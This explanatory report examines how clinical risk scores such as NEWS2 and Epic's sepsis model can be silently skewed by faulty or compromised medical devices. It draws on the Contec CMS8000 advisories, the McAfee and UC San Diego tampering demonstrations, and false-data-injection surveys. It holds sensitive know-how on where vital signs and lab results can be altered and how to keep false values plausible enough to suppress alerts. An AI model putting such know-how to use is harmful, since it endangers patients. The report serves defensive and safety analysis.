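# Compromised Medical Devices and Silent Errors in AI Clinical Risk Scores

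## Clinical risk scores and the readings they depend on

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to suffer a given outcome, such as sepsis or death, within a given time. Hospitals compute these scores from information they already collect, such as pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level, blood tests, and a nurse's note that the patient seems confused. A risk model is the rule or trained program that turns this information into a score. When the score reaches a set level, called the alert threshold, staff must act, usually by examining the patient sooner than planned.

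A risk model works only from the data it receives, so one wrong reading can make the score wrong without any visible fault. The reading may be wrong for an ordinary reason, such as a cold finger under an oxygen probe, or because the device is compromised, meaning that an unauthorised person can change its software, settings or output. The score may also be wrong because the model's developers trained it on records of doubtful origin.

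Many of these scores are for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States and a 4% rise in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed. The early signs are vague and differ between patients, so hospitals want a score that detects them before a busy doctor would.

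### A points table and a trained model

The simplest risk model is a table that fits on one sheet of paper. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) is the standard British tool for spotting patients who are getting worse. It is also used in many places outside the UK (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, 2025). The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the method. A nurse takes six measurements and gives each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the normal range. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The highest possible total is 20.

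| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation, usual scale (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
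| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or less than alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A separate oxygen scale applies to patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, most often because of chronic lung disease. Their doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92% because too much oxygen can harm them. In a patient receiving oxygen, a reading of 97% scores 3 points on this scale and none on the usual one. The points for a reading therefore depend on the clinician's choice of scale, which is recorded elsewhere.

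The total score determines who responds and how quickly. At 1 to 4 points, a nurse assesses the patient. At 5 or 6, a ward doctor or acute team nurse reviews the patient urgently, and staff repeat the measurements at least every hour. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and the patient goes onto continuous monitoring. A single measurement worth 3 points also calls for an urgent review, whatever the total. When staff suspect infection, *Managing suspected sepsis*, a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), adds deadlines. A patient who scores 7 or more should receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour of the calculation, unless they have already had them for the same episode. A clinician should review a patient who scores 5 or 6 within the hour, and antibiotics may wait for the findings of that review.

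NEWS2 produces points rather than a probability, but higher scores indicate higher risk. In an audit of 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, reported by the Royal College of Physicians, 5.5% of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. The College tells staff that their own concern about a patient always overrides a low score.

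Developers build a trained model without such a table, by giving a program the records of many past patients. The program finds combinations of data that tended to come before the outcome. The best-known example is the Early Detection of Sepsis Model from Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record (EHR) software. Most risk models take their inputs from these digital patient records. Dutta and colleagues tested the model's second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. That version is a large set of decision trees, which the hospital group trained on about 250,000 of its own patient visits. The inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures. Every 15 minutes the model gave every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100, which was not a percentage chance of sepsis.

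A nurse who suspects a bad reading can redo a NEWS2 total in a minute and see which measurement contributed most to it, but nobody can do that at the bedside with a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

Trained models can still be useful. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a sepsis model called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient visits. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed, though the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the alert from differences between the two groups of patients. A second review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, describes an emergency department where sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving a model's alerts.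 By contrast, the first version of Epic's model caught a third of sepsis cases in independent testing, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Hospitals have adopted these models quickly anyway. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The figure includes AI used for billing and missed appointments, but about nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Among hospitals in larger systems, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Of all the hospitals using it, 80% got at least some of it from their EHR vendor.

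The best recent figures on sepsis models come from Poon, Lemak and colleagues' (2025) *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey of 43 non-profit US health systems in autumn 2024. Two thirds had deployed a sepsis model in at least part of the organisation, and 56% had done the same with a model for clinical deterioration. Only 38% of those working on such risk models reported a high degree of success. All 43 belonged to one collaborative, so these percentages may not hold for hospitals in general. By Epic's own count, 125 organisations were using the first version of its sepsis model in May 2025 and 78 were using the second.

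### One oxygen reading, from finger to alert

A ward patient's oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen, might read 93%. To produce this number, a clip on the finger shines red and infrared light through the tissue, and the device estimates saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs.

The bedside monitor displays the result and makes the first checks. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes monitors in four adult intensive care units that sound a technical alarm, distinct from alarms about the patient's condition, when they cannot measure properly. *Integration of real-time patient vital signs into an electronic transport checklist* describes a checklist for moving patients around a hospital. It flags missing signals, poor signal quality and possible sensor disconnection, and staff must then confirm the problem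 at the bedside. All these checks are on the signal, so they can miss a wrong reading. A clip that sits firmly on a cold finger may still give a steady but wrong figure, and the monitor has no second measurement of the blood to compare it with. Nurses interviewed for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* described looking at the patient and the sensor to work out which odd readings were real.

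The 93% reading travels from the monitor to a gateway, a computer that collects readings from many devices and passes them on. A central station did this job in the four intensive care units, and an interface then converted the data into HL7, the message format that most hospital systems share. Some information can be lost at this stage. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Technical challenges related to implementation of a formula one real time data*, the central station could send on numbers such as heart rate but not the waveforms behind them. A program that receives only the number therefore cannot check for a ragged pulse trace, which would make a clinician doubt the saturation reading.

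The reading must also be linked to a patient. HL7's *Point-of-Care Device Implementation Guide* refers to standard profiles for carrying device readings to medical records and decision support software. In the common arrangement HL7 describes, the device or gateway is responsible for the observation, and other hospital systems are responsible for the patient's identity and location. Matching the two guards against filing the reading under the wrong person, but it does not check whether the reading is accurate, so the match would still succeed if the true saturation were 89%.

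The messages then go through the interface engine, the software that passes them between devices, laboratories and the EHR. It can rewrite a message into the form each receiving system expects and forward copies to several systems. The receiving system may send back an acknowledgement, but Haselhorst (2017), in *HL7 Data Interfaces in Medical Environments*, points out that this often confirms only that the message arrived. The receiving system has to check whether the contents are valid or even reasonable, if anyone has set it up to do so. Some hospitals may have added their own checks since 2017.

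The EHR can check a value's format and whether it falls within a permitted range. It rejects a saturation of 930%, or a word where a number belongs, but accepts the 93%, as it would 89% or 97%. In many hospitals, staff no longer type in the figure. *Closing the Loop*, a technical report from 2025, lists monitors that send vital signs straight to the record. This prevents typing mistakes, but it also removes a point at which a nurse saw the number and the patient together.

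The risk model then collects its inputs, and the software must handle any missing values. In the version that Dutta and colleagues tested, a patient with no entry for oxygen delivery counted as breathing room air. That is a sensible default, since most patients are. But if a patient is on oxygen and nobody has recorded it, the model treats a saturation of 93% as a reading on room air, which would be a much healthier sign than 93% on oxygen. The same omission on a NEWS2 chart would make the score 2 points too low.

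The software calculates the score and decides whether to send an alert in the last step. Under NEWS2, the 93% reading earns 2 points; in a trained model, it is combined with dozens of other inputs. The software calculates correctly, compares the result with the threshold and notifies the right ward if the threshold is met. The Royal College of Physicians asks hospitals that automate NEWS2 to leave its scoring and thresholds unaltered, which protects the calculation. The reading has by then passed checks of signal, identity, format and range, but none of them compared it with the actual oxygen level in the patient's blood.

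### Measuring how data and models go wrong

Measurement bias is an error that shifts readings in one direction. A probe that shows every patient's saturation 2 points too high is biased, while one that is 2 points high on one reading and 2 points low on the next is noisy. Averaging several readings removes most of the noise but does not reduce the bias.

Data shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs or outcomes compared with a reference period. If 10% of patients had an oxygen saturation below 94% last summer and 20% do this winter, the data have shifted. The cause could be influenza or a new batch of probes that read low.

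Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and at 1.0 the model ranks every such pair correctly. Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train the model. The same scores gave 0.94 and 0.85 under two other accepted definitions, so an AUROC means little unless one knows which outcome it refers to.

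Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients and about 10 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated for that group. If 20 develop it, the predicted risk was half the observed rate. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a fault halved every patient's predicted risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but far fewer patients would reach a fixed alert threshold. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would miss the fault.

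Published research gives little guidance on thresholds. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found that studies of sepsis models in intensive care commonly reported an AUROC but did not consistently report false alerts or performance at a given threshold. Dutta and colleagues did report these figures for the Epic model. At a threshold of 9 out of 100, it caught 82% of the visits that involved sepsis, and staff would have had to evaluate almost nine patients to find each true case.

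Model drift is a decline in a model's performance over time, such as a fall in AUROC from 0.85 in the first year to 0.78 by the third. Data shift often causes drift, but a model can also perform as well after a shift as it did before. At Mass General Brigham, researchers computed AUROC weekly for almost six months and detected no drift.

### When an error is silent

An error in a risk score is silent when the values behind it are plausible, no system reports a fault, and the score still changes. A saturation of 130% is not silent, because a range check can catch it. Nor is a probe that falls off and sets off a technical alarm. If the patient's true saturation is 93% and the record shows 96%, the NEWS2 total is 2 points too low and every system involved is working normally. That is a silent error. (Researchers also speak of a "silent" trial when a model runs with its scores hidden from staff,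 as the one at Mass General Brigham did. That is a different use of the word.)

Such an error can be accidental, as with the cold finger and the unrecorded oxygen mask. Accidental errors are surely the most common kind. Because nobody directs them at particular patients, a badly fitting probe is as likely to affect a patient far from the alert threshold as one just below it.

Errors in readings can also be deliberate. An unauthorized person may alter a device's settings, a message on its way to the EHR, or the records a hospital will use to train its next model. Altering the readings a model receives during use is called false data injection, and altering its training data is called data poisoning. Security researchers have found weaknesses in medical devices and hospital networks that would allow some of these changes. An attacker can keep an altered reading within the permitted range and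 use it where a point or two in the risk score determines whether an alert goes out.

Data of unknown origin are harder to classify. A hospital or vendor may train a model on a dataset without documentation of its provenance, meaning who collected it, from which patients, with what equipment, and who has edited it since. An oddity in such a dataset could come from a faulty probe, a different kind of patient or tampering, and there may be no one left to ask. With a live reading, a nurse can check by moving the clip to another finger.

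## Where readings can be altered before they reach the model

A reading passes through the device's own software, then over a network link to a central station or gateway, and sometimes through a phone, before it reaches the risk model. Blood results arrive through the laboratory's computers. Moving a pulse oximeter's clip to another finger tests the probe, but it can't reveal a change made to the number afterwards. If someone alters a reading inside the monitor, the bedside screen and the patient's record show the same false number. If they alter it after it leaves the monitor, the screen is still right, and a nurse who compares it with the record can see the difference.

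### Device software

A bedside monitor is a small computer. Its software turns electrical signals from the sensors into the numbers on the screen and in the patient's record, so anyone who can replace the software can control those numbers.

The Contec CMS8000, made by the Chinese company Contec Medical Systems, became the best-known example in January 2025. It measures pulse, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate, which fill five of the seven rows in the NEWS2 table. Epsimed sells the same monitor under the name MN-120. Agnidipta Sarkar, a security executive quoted by SC Media, said it is hard to find precise figures for how many are in use, and thought resellers might have rebranded some for clinics and home care.

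On 30 January 2025, two US agencies issued warnings about the Contec CMS8000 monitor. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had examined three versions of the monitor's built-in software after receiving a report from an outside researcher. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function in all three versions that connects to a fixed internet address and overwrites the monitor's files with files from that address. The function did not check whether the new files were genuine and kept no record of what it had replaced, so a hospital could not tell what software its monitor was running. CISA saw monitors try to reach the address, which belonged to a university, but observed no exchange with it.

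CISA also set up a monitor on a simulated network with an invented patient, a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen probe and heart leads. When the monitor started, it began sending the patient's details and readings to the same address. CISA thought it very unlikely that the copying function was an ordinary update feature and called it a backdoor, a hidden means of access to a device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published its own warning, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). An unauthorised user could crash a monitor, or take control of it and corrupt its data, and could do this to every vulnerable Contec monitor on a network at once. A false reading on one monitor affects one patient's score, but the same bias on every monitor in a ward would look like a data shift, as if the patients had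 changed. The FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks, or to stop using them if that was impossible, and told staff to watch for displayed readings that did not match the patient's condition. It also said that it knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the vulnerabilities.

Claroty, which sells security products for hospitals and industry, disagreed with CISA about intent. Its researchers bought a CMS8000 and read the software from its memory chip. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec prints the address in its manuals and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central computer. On this account, the monitor was supposed to fetch updates from a machine inside the hospital. But Contec had picked an address on the public internet, so a monitor in a hospital with a different network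 set-up would try to fetch updates from outside the hospital. Claroty found no suitable file server at the address and could start an update only by pressing a button on the monitor as it switched on. It concluded that the most likely explanation was a dangerously insecure design, with no malicious intent.

CISA revised its advisory a few weeks later. *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* keeps the word "backdoor" in a heading, but the text under it states more mildly that the function "could serve as a backdoor". The advisory lists Claroty's button-press route separately from the function CISA had found, which starts when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. Both need a person at the monitor, but a third flaw could let an attacker elsewhere on the network run their own program on some versions of the monitor, whatever Contec intended with the address.

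Claroty's strong evidence from the manuals makes a planted backdoor less likely. But a deliberate weakness and an accidental one would affect a risk score in much the same way. Claroty had shown at a conference in 2022 that it could replace software on a CMS8000 and fake a patient's vital signs. Someone who did the same on a ward could cause the silent error described earlier, in which a saturation of 93% is recorded as 96%, and the screen would also show 96%.

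In May 2025 the FDA classed a recall of the monitor as Class II, the middle of its three levels. In July it announced a patch from Contec that removes the monitor's networking. A patched monitor can't send readings to the record, so a nurse has to read the number beside the patient and enter it by hand, which restores a check that automatic transfer had removed. In October, after inspecting Contec's factory, the agency sent a warning letter, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), saying it was taking steps to refuse the company's devices entry to the US until Contec corrected its violations. The agency also criticised Contec for failing to verify that customers understood what the recall required, so monitors already on wards may still be connected.

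In 2026 the response was mostly political. In March, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state health agencies and universities to list their networked medical devices (FOX 26 Houston, *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices*, 2026). He also asked the state's cyber agency to consider banning the two monitors. In May, Senator Tom Cotton asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before 29 March 2023, and in June he introduced a bill that would direct the FDA to review and recall such devices (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Americans from Chinese-Made Medical Devices*, 2026). These actions mostly concern patient data leaving the country. Cotton's letter (Cotton, 2026) also warns that an attacker could alter displays and cause misdiagnosis, but it cites no case of this happening.

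### The link to the central station

In 2018 researchers at the security company McAfee altered a bedside monitor's readings without changing its software. As they describe in *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds*, they bought the monitor and a matching central station, both made around 2004, on eBay and connected a device that simulates a heartbeat. Several local hospitals told them they still used these models. The monitor sent its readings unencrypted, and the station had no reliable way to confirm where they came from.

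The researchers first replaced the monitor with a hobbyist's computer, which sent the station a steady heart rate of 80 beats per minute. Then they put the real monitor back and changed its readings on the way to the station, which displayed a heart rate of 180. The bedside screen still showed the true rate. An attacker would need to be on the same network and understand how the two machines communicate.

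A false pulse of 180 would add 3 points to a NEWS2 total, enough on its own to call for an urgent review. A doctor would then come to the bedside and might see the true pulse on the monitor. A false, steady reading of 80 is more worrying. If a patient's pulse rose from 80 to 135, the score should rise by 3 points, but the false reading would prevent that and nobody would receive an alert. Staff might not notice the switch to false readings either. Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised McAfee, said a brief loss of signal would probably go unnoticed because it often happens when patients move or change clothes.

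McAfee did not connect the station to a patient record or a risk model. Whether a false reading would reach either depends on how the hospital connects its systems. In the four intensive care units described earlier, the central station passed readings on towards other systems, so a false value there could have been passed on too. Where monitors send readings straight to the EHR, a change at the central station might mislead the person watching it without affecting the risk score.

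### Laboratory messages

Blood results take a different path, from the laboratory's instruments and computers to the EHR. At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2018, two doctors and a computer scientist from the University of California showed that they could change results along the way. According to UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018), they built a test bed from laboratory devices, computers and servers, and did not enter any hospital's system. They ran blood and urine tests, intercepted the results and sent altered versions to a medical records system.

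One alteration made normal blood results look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that doctors treat with an insulin drip. Another made a normal potassium level look extremely low. The researchers warned that treating either false result could kill a healthy patient. They exploited known weaknesses in how HL7 messages were sent, as plain text over networks that required no password or other proof of identity. Their new contribution was to show how these weaknesses could harm patients.

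The researchers wanted to show how a false result could mislead a doctor, and they did not test a risk model. A false laboratory result would not change a NEWS2 score, which uses no laboratory values. Epic's sepsis model uses them, so a false result could raise or lower its score. The same access would let an attacker replace an abnormal result with a normal one, which could lower the score of a patient who needed attention. The HL7 acknowledgement would not reveal the change. The laboratory would still hold the correct result, but someone would have to think of comparing it with the altered one.

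### What has changed since 2018

The California researchers hoped that hospitals would move to Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a newer standard that allows encrypted communication. Encryption makes it much harder to read or change a message in transit, if the hospital switches it on and the receiving system checks who sent the message. But encryption can't correct a false reading from the monitor itself, because a monitor with altered software would encrypt the wrong number.

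CISA found that the Contec CMS8000, a newer patient monitor, sends patient data as plain text by default, much as the 2004 monitor that McAfee tested did. Contec was still making the CMS8000 when the FDA inspected its factory in June 2025.

Since 2023 the FDA has required manufacturers to demonstrate better security before it clears a new device for sale, but Cotton points out that this requirement does not cover devices that were already on the market. Hospitals replace monitors slowly. McAfee's monitor was about 14 years old when local hospitals said they still used the model. At that rate, a monitor made in 2022 could still be on a ward in 2036.

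Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries that manufacturers of AI devices submit to the FDA. No summary from before 2014 mentioned a security risk assessment, and recent ones increasingly do. For more than 65% of the devices, though, the manufacturer either gave no information about its method or used one the researchers considered inadequate.

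### Phones, gateways and other computers in between

Some medical devices send their readings through a phone. The most detailed example in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) is an app for people with diabetes. A sensor on the body measures glucose and sends the reading by Bluetooth to the phone, which forwards it to a server. A model there predicts the patient's glucose level, and the app suggests a dose of insulin. Known weaknesses in some meters, in Bluetooth and in phones could let an attacker change the reading before it reaches the server. The researchers showed in a computer experiment that altered readings could mislead a glucose model, but they did not attack a real patient's equipment.

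The company that makes the app may have secured its own software well and still receive false data, because it does not control which meter or phone a patient connects. The weaknesses can also combine. Even a flaw that only lets someone read data on the phone can help an attacker who can also alter readings from the meter, because knowing when the patient last ate and took insulin makes it easier to choose believable values.

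A hospital gateway does a similar job for many patients at once. If someone altered readings there, every connected patient's score could be wrong even though the bedside screens all showed the correct readings. This is an inference from the gateway's position in the network, since neither McAfee nor Elnawawy and colleagues tested one.

An ordinary computer attached to a medical device can also be the weak point. IDx-DR is an AI program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known weakness in the camera it uses, but the camera came with a computer running Windows 7, and Windows 7 has several known weaknesses. The developers had assessed the security of their own program but not of the camera or its computer.

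### Eleven of fifteen devices

The same research group, based mainly at the University of British Columbia, looked for such weaknesses in 15 AI devices that the FDA has authorised. Mitra and colleagues report that 11 were susceptible to false data injection, which could have consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

The group reached this figure from published documents, without attacking any of the devices. Elnawawy and colleagues describe the method in detail for a similar survey of 20 devices. The researchers identified the type of model in each device from its FDA summary or the manufacturer's website, and guessed if neither gave it. They then looked for published attacks on that type of model. They also listed the equipment that could supply the device with data and searched research papers and vulnerability databases for known weaknesses in that equipment.

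The 2025 table cites a weakness in connected equipment, a phone's software or an online service for 11 of the devices. For the other four it lists only a Bluetooth or internet connection. These examples show how much the evidence varies:

| Device | Purpose | Weak point listed | Where an attacker would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardioLogs | Detects abnormal heart rhythms | Portable heart monitors | Nearby |
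| GI Genius | Finds lesions in the bowel | Endoscope cameras | Anywhere with network access |
| MammoScreen | Detects breast cancer | Server that stores medical images | Anywhere with network access |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | Windows 7 computer supplied with the camera | Anywhere with network access |
| Dreamed Advisor Pro | Advises on diabetes treatment | Blood glucose meter | Not stated |
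| BrainScope TBI | Assesses brain injury | Internet connection only | Not stated |

A known weakness in a connected device is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that an attack would work in a particular hospital. The weakness listed for CardioLogs affects only Medtronic heart monitors, so a clinic that uses another brand does not have it. A hospital may have replaced the Windows 7 computer. Even where the weakness is present, an attacker has to reach the equipment and send a false value that the software accepts, and that value must change the model's output enough to affect a decision. Elnawawy and colleagues also had to guess the type of model in 8 of the 15 devices, so some of the published attacks they cite may not apply. They say that a known attack on a type of model does not establish that a device using it is vulnerable.

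The survey supports the conclusion that a manufacturer can't judge the safety of a model's inputs by examining the model alone. That applies equally to a deterioration score that takes its readings from a dozen kinds of monitor. The survey doesn't show that 73% of all medical AI is open to false data, because its 15 devices were not a random sample of the more than 1,000 the FDA had authorised by December 2024. Five of the 15 manage diabetes, and none calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis or deterioration.

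### How likely is deliberate tampering?

The demonstrations above show that people can alter readings on real equipment, but none took place in a working hospital or involved a clinical risk score. When they issued their notices about the Contec monitor, the FDA knew of no related incidents and CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weaknesses.

One reason to think such tampering is rare is that most criminals who attack health care want money. In February 2024 a gang locked the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee that it had paid a ransom of $22 million. Extortion works only if the victim notices, so an attacker who altered a few oxygen readings would earn nothing without announcing it. An attacker with a reason to stay quiet would probably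 have a particular patient in mind, and the California researchers thought heads of state and celebrities were likelier targets than the general public. They also thought a hostile state might use such attacks to disrupt health care on a large scale.

The opposing view is that successful tampering would never appear in the figures. A false reading within the normal range looks like any other reading, and patients vary so much that an unusual score may not raise suspicion. The Contec monitor kept no record of the files it replaced, so a hospital might have nothing to examine afterwards. Reports of problems can also go missing. An FDA inspection found that Contec had left several complaints from online shops, and one from Canada's device regulator, out of its complaint log and had not assessed whether it should report them to the FDA. The FDA's letter does not say that any of these complaints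 involved tampering, but the omissions make it less reassuring that the agency knew of no incidents.

This second argument shows that the true number could be higher than the reported number, which is zero for the Contec monitor, but gives no reason to think it is large. The argument would be equally true if nobody had ever altered a reading, so it isn't evidence that someone has. The argument from motive seems stronger for an ordinary patient on an ordinary ward, though it is weaker for a prominent patient or for a hospital that an intruder has already entered for another purpose. A gang that breaks in to demand a ransom may also gain the access needed to change readings.

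Accidental faults are a much better documented source of bad data than tampering. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse event reports to the FDA about AI devices, which found that more than 80% of the events involved problems in acquiring data, such as missing or wrong readings. The study covers only reported events, so it excludes errors that nobody noticed. When a hospital finds a run of implausible scores, a faulty probe or a badly configured interface is still a more likely cause than tampering, but checking for these faults should not involve wiping the device before someone has examined its software.

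## How a small measurement error changes a risk score

An oxygen reading that is 3 points too high may change nothing or may cancel an alert, depending on the patient and the model. This is true whether the error comes from a faulty probe or a tampered monitor.

### A NEWS2 total that falls from 5 to 3

A ward patient breathing room air might have an oxygen saturation of 93%, a breathing rate of 22 a minute and a pulse of 95, with all other measurements normal. The Royal College of Physicians' chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives 2 points for the saturation, 2 for the breathing rate and 1 for the pulse. The total is 5, the threshold for an urgent review. If the monitor reads the saturation 3 percentage points too high, it shows 96%, which scores 0, and the total falls to 3.

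The patient then misses the urgent review and waits longer for the next check. Under the College's companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), staff repeat the measurements at least hourly at a total score of 5 but may wait four to six hours at 3. The same monitor will probably supply the next reading.

The separate rule about single measurements doesn't help, because none of this patient's measurements scores 3. The Royal College of Physicians points out that a total can reach 12 without any single measurement scoring 3.

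An error of one percentage point would have been enough to prevent the urgent review, since 94% scores 1 and the total would be 4. But the number of points lost does not rise steadily with the size of the error or with how ill the patient is. This is what a monitor reading 3 points high does at different true saturations:

| True saturation (%) | Monitor shows (%) | Correct points | Points given | Points lost |
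|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 89 | 92 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 | 93 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 94 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 92 | 95 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 93 | 96 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 94 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 96 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sickest patient in the table loses nothing, because 88% and 91% both score 3.

On the separate oxygen scale for patients with a target of 88–92%, the same fault can raise the score. A patient on oxygen whose true saturation is 92% should score 0, but the monitor shows 95%, which scores 2. If staff move the monitor between beds, it can hide one patient's deterioration and then cause a false alarm about the next.

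### The same error in a logistic model

Logistic regression is a common way to build a trained model, and it is simple enough to follow an error through by hand. The model works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 10% is odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The model calculates the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds:

log-odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

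Each x is an input, such as saturation or pulse. Each b is a coefficient, the weight for that input fitted to data from past patients, and a is a constant. If one input is wrong by d, the model calculates b(x + d) instead of bx. This shifts the log-odds by b × d whatever the patient's other readings are, which multiplies the odds by e^(b×d).

Suppose the coefficient for saturation is −0.20 per percentage point, an invented figure. The minus sign means a higher saturation lowers the risk. A reading 3 points too high shifts the log-odds by −0.20 × 3 = −0.60, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.60), or about 0.549. For the patient with a 10% risk, the calculated odds fall to 0.061, which gives a risk of 0.061 / 1.061, or about 5.7%.

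The same error lowers a risk score of 2% to 1.1% and a score of 50% to 35%. It nearly halves low scores. Scores around 50% change less in proportion, but they fall by the most percentage points.

A smaller coefficient makes the model less sensitive to the error. At −0.05 per percentage point, the 10% risk would fall only to 8.7%. A model with dozens of inputs often spreads the weight across related measurements, such as breathing rate and oxygen delivery, so one wrong reading may change the score less. However, one fault can affect several inputs, because a pulse oximeter usually supplies the pulse as well as the saturation. If it also reads the pulse 10 beats too low, and the coefficient for pulse is 0.02 per beat, the pulse error adds −0.20 to the −0.60 shift from saturation. The total shift is −0.80, and the risk falls to 4.8%. Errors that shift the score in opposite directions can cancel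 out.

### Models made of decision trees

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a large set of decision trees, so b × d does not apply to it. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the saturation is below 94%. For example, a single tree might predict a risk of 12% below that cut-off and 5% at or above it. An error that turns 93% into 94% would then cut the predicted risk by more than half, while a larger error that turns 89% into 92% would not change it.

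Combining the results of hundreds of trees makes these jumps smaller, because the trees have different cut-offs and a small error usually changes the answer in only some of them. The cut-offs may still cluster, perhaps around the saturation at which clinicians usually start oxygen. A tree may also use saturation only for patients who are breathing fast, so the same 3-point error could change one patient's score sharply and not affect another's.

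Finding out how such a model responds to measurement error requires testing it. The 2026 article *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* suggests using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly changes the inputs within their known measurement error, recalculates the score thousands of times and records how much it varies. To study a bias, one would shift all the readings in the same direction. The article adds that laboratories still have no single agreed way to calculate uncertainty for machine learning.

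### Patients near the threshold

Suppose a hospital using the logistic model sends an alert at a risk of 8%. A patient whose correct risk is 2% would not trigger an alert with or without the error. The error lowers a correct risk of 40% to 27%, which still triggers one. Patients lose their alerts if their correct risk is between 8% and about 13.7%, because the error lowers their calculated risk below 8%. The harm from a given bias therefore depends heavily on how many patients are in that range.

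The Royal College of Physicians cites an estimate that in a typical large acute hospital about 20% of sets of measurements score 5 or more on the NEWS chart, and about 10% score 7 or more. So around one set in ten scores 5 or 6, where losing 2 points would take the total below the threshold for urgent review. Not all of those patients have a saturation at which a faulty monitor would lower their score by 2 points, so fewer are at risk from this fault.

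*Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* offers some direct evidence. Staff measured breathing rates from five videos with known true rates, giving 448 measurements of each. One of the scores calculated from these measurements was qSOFA, a short sepsis checklist that gives a point for 22 breaths a minute or more. When the true rate was 28, 6.7% of measurements were too low to earn the point, and at exactly 22, 12.5% were. Below the cut-off, about 6% of measurements wrongly earned the point at a true rate of 13, and about 14% did at 19. Across all the videos, wrong counts changed the NEWS score in 18.2% of cases and the older, related Modified Early Warning Score in 37.1%.

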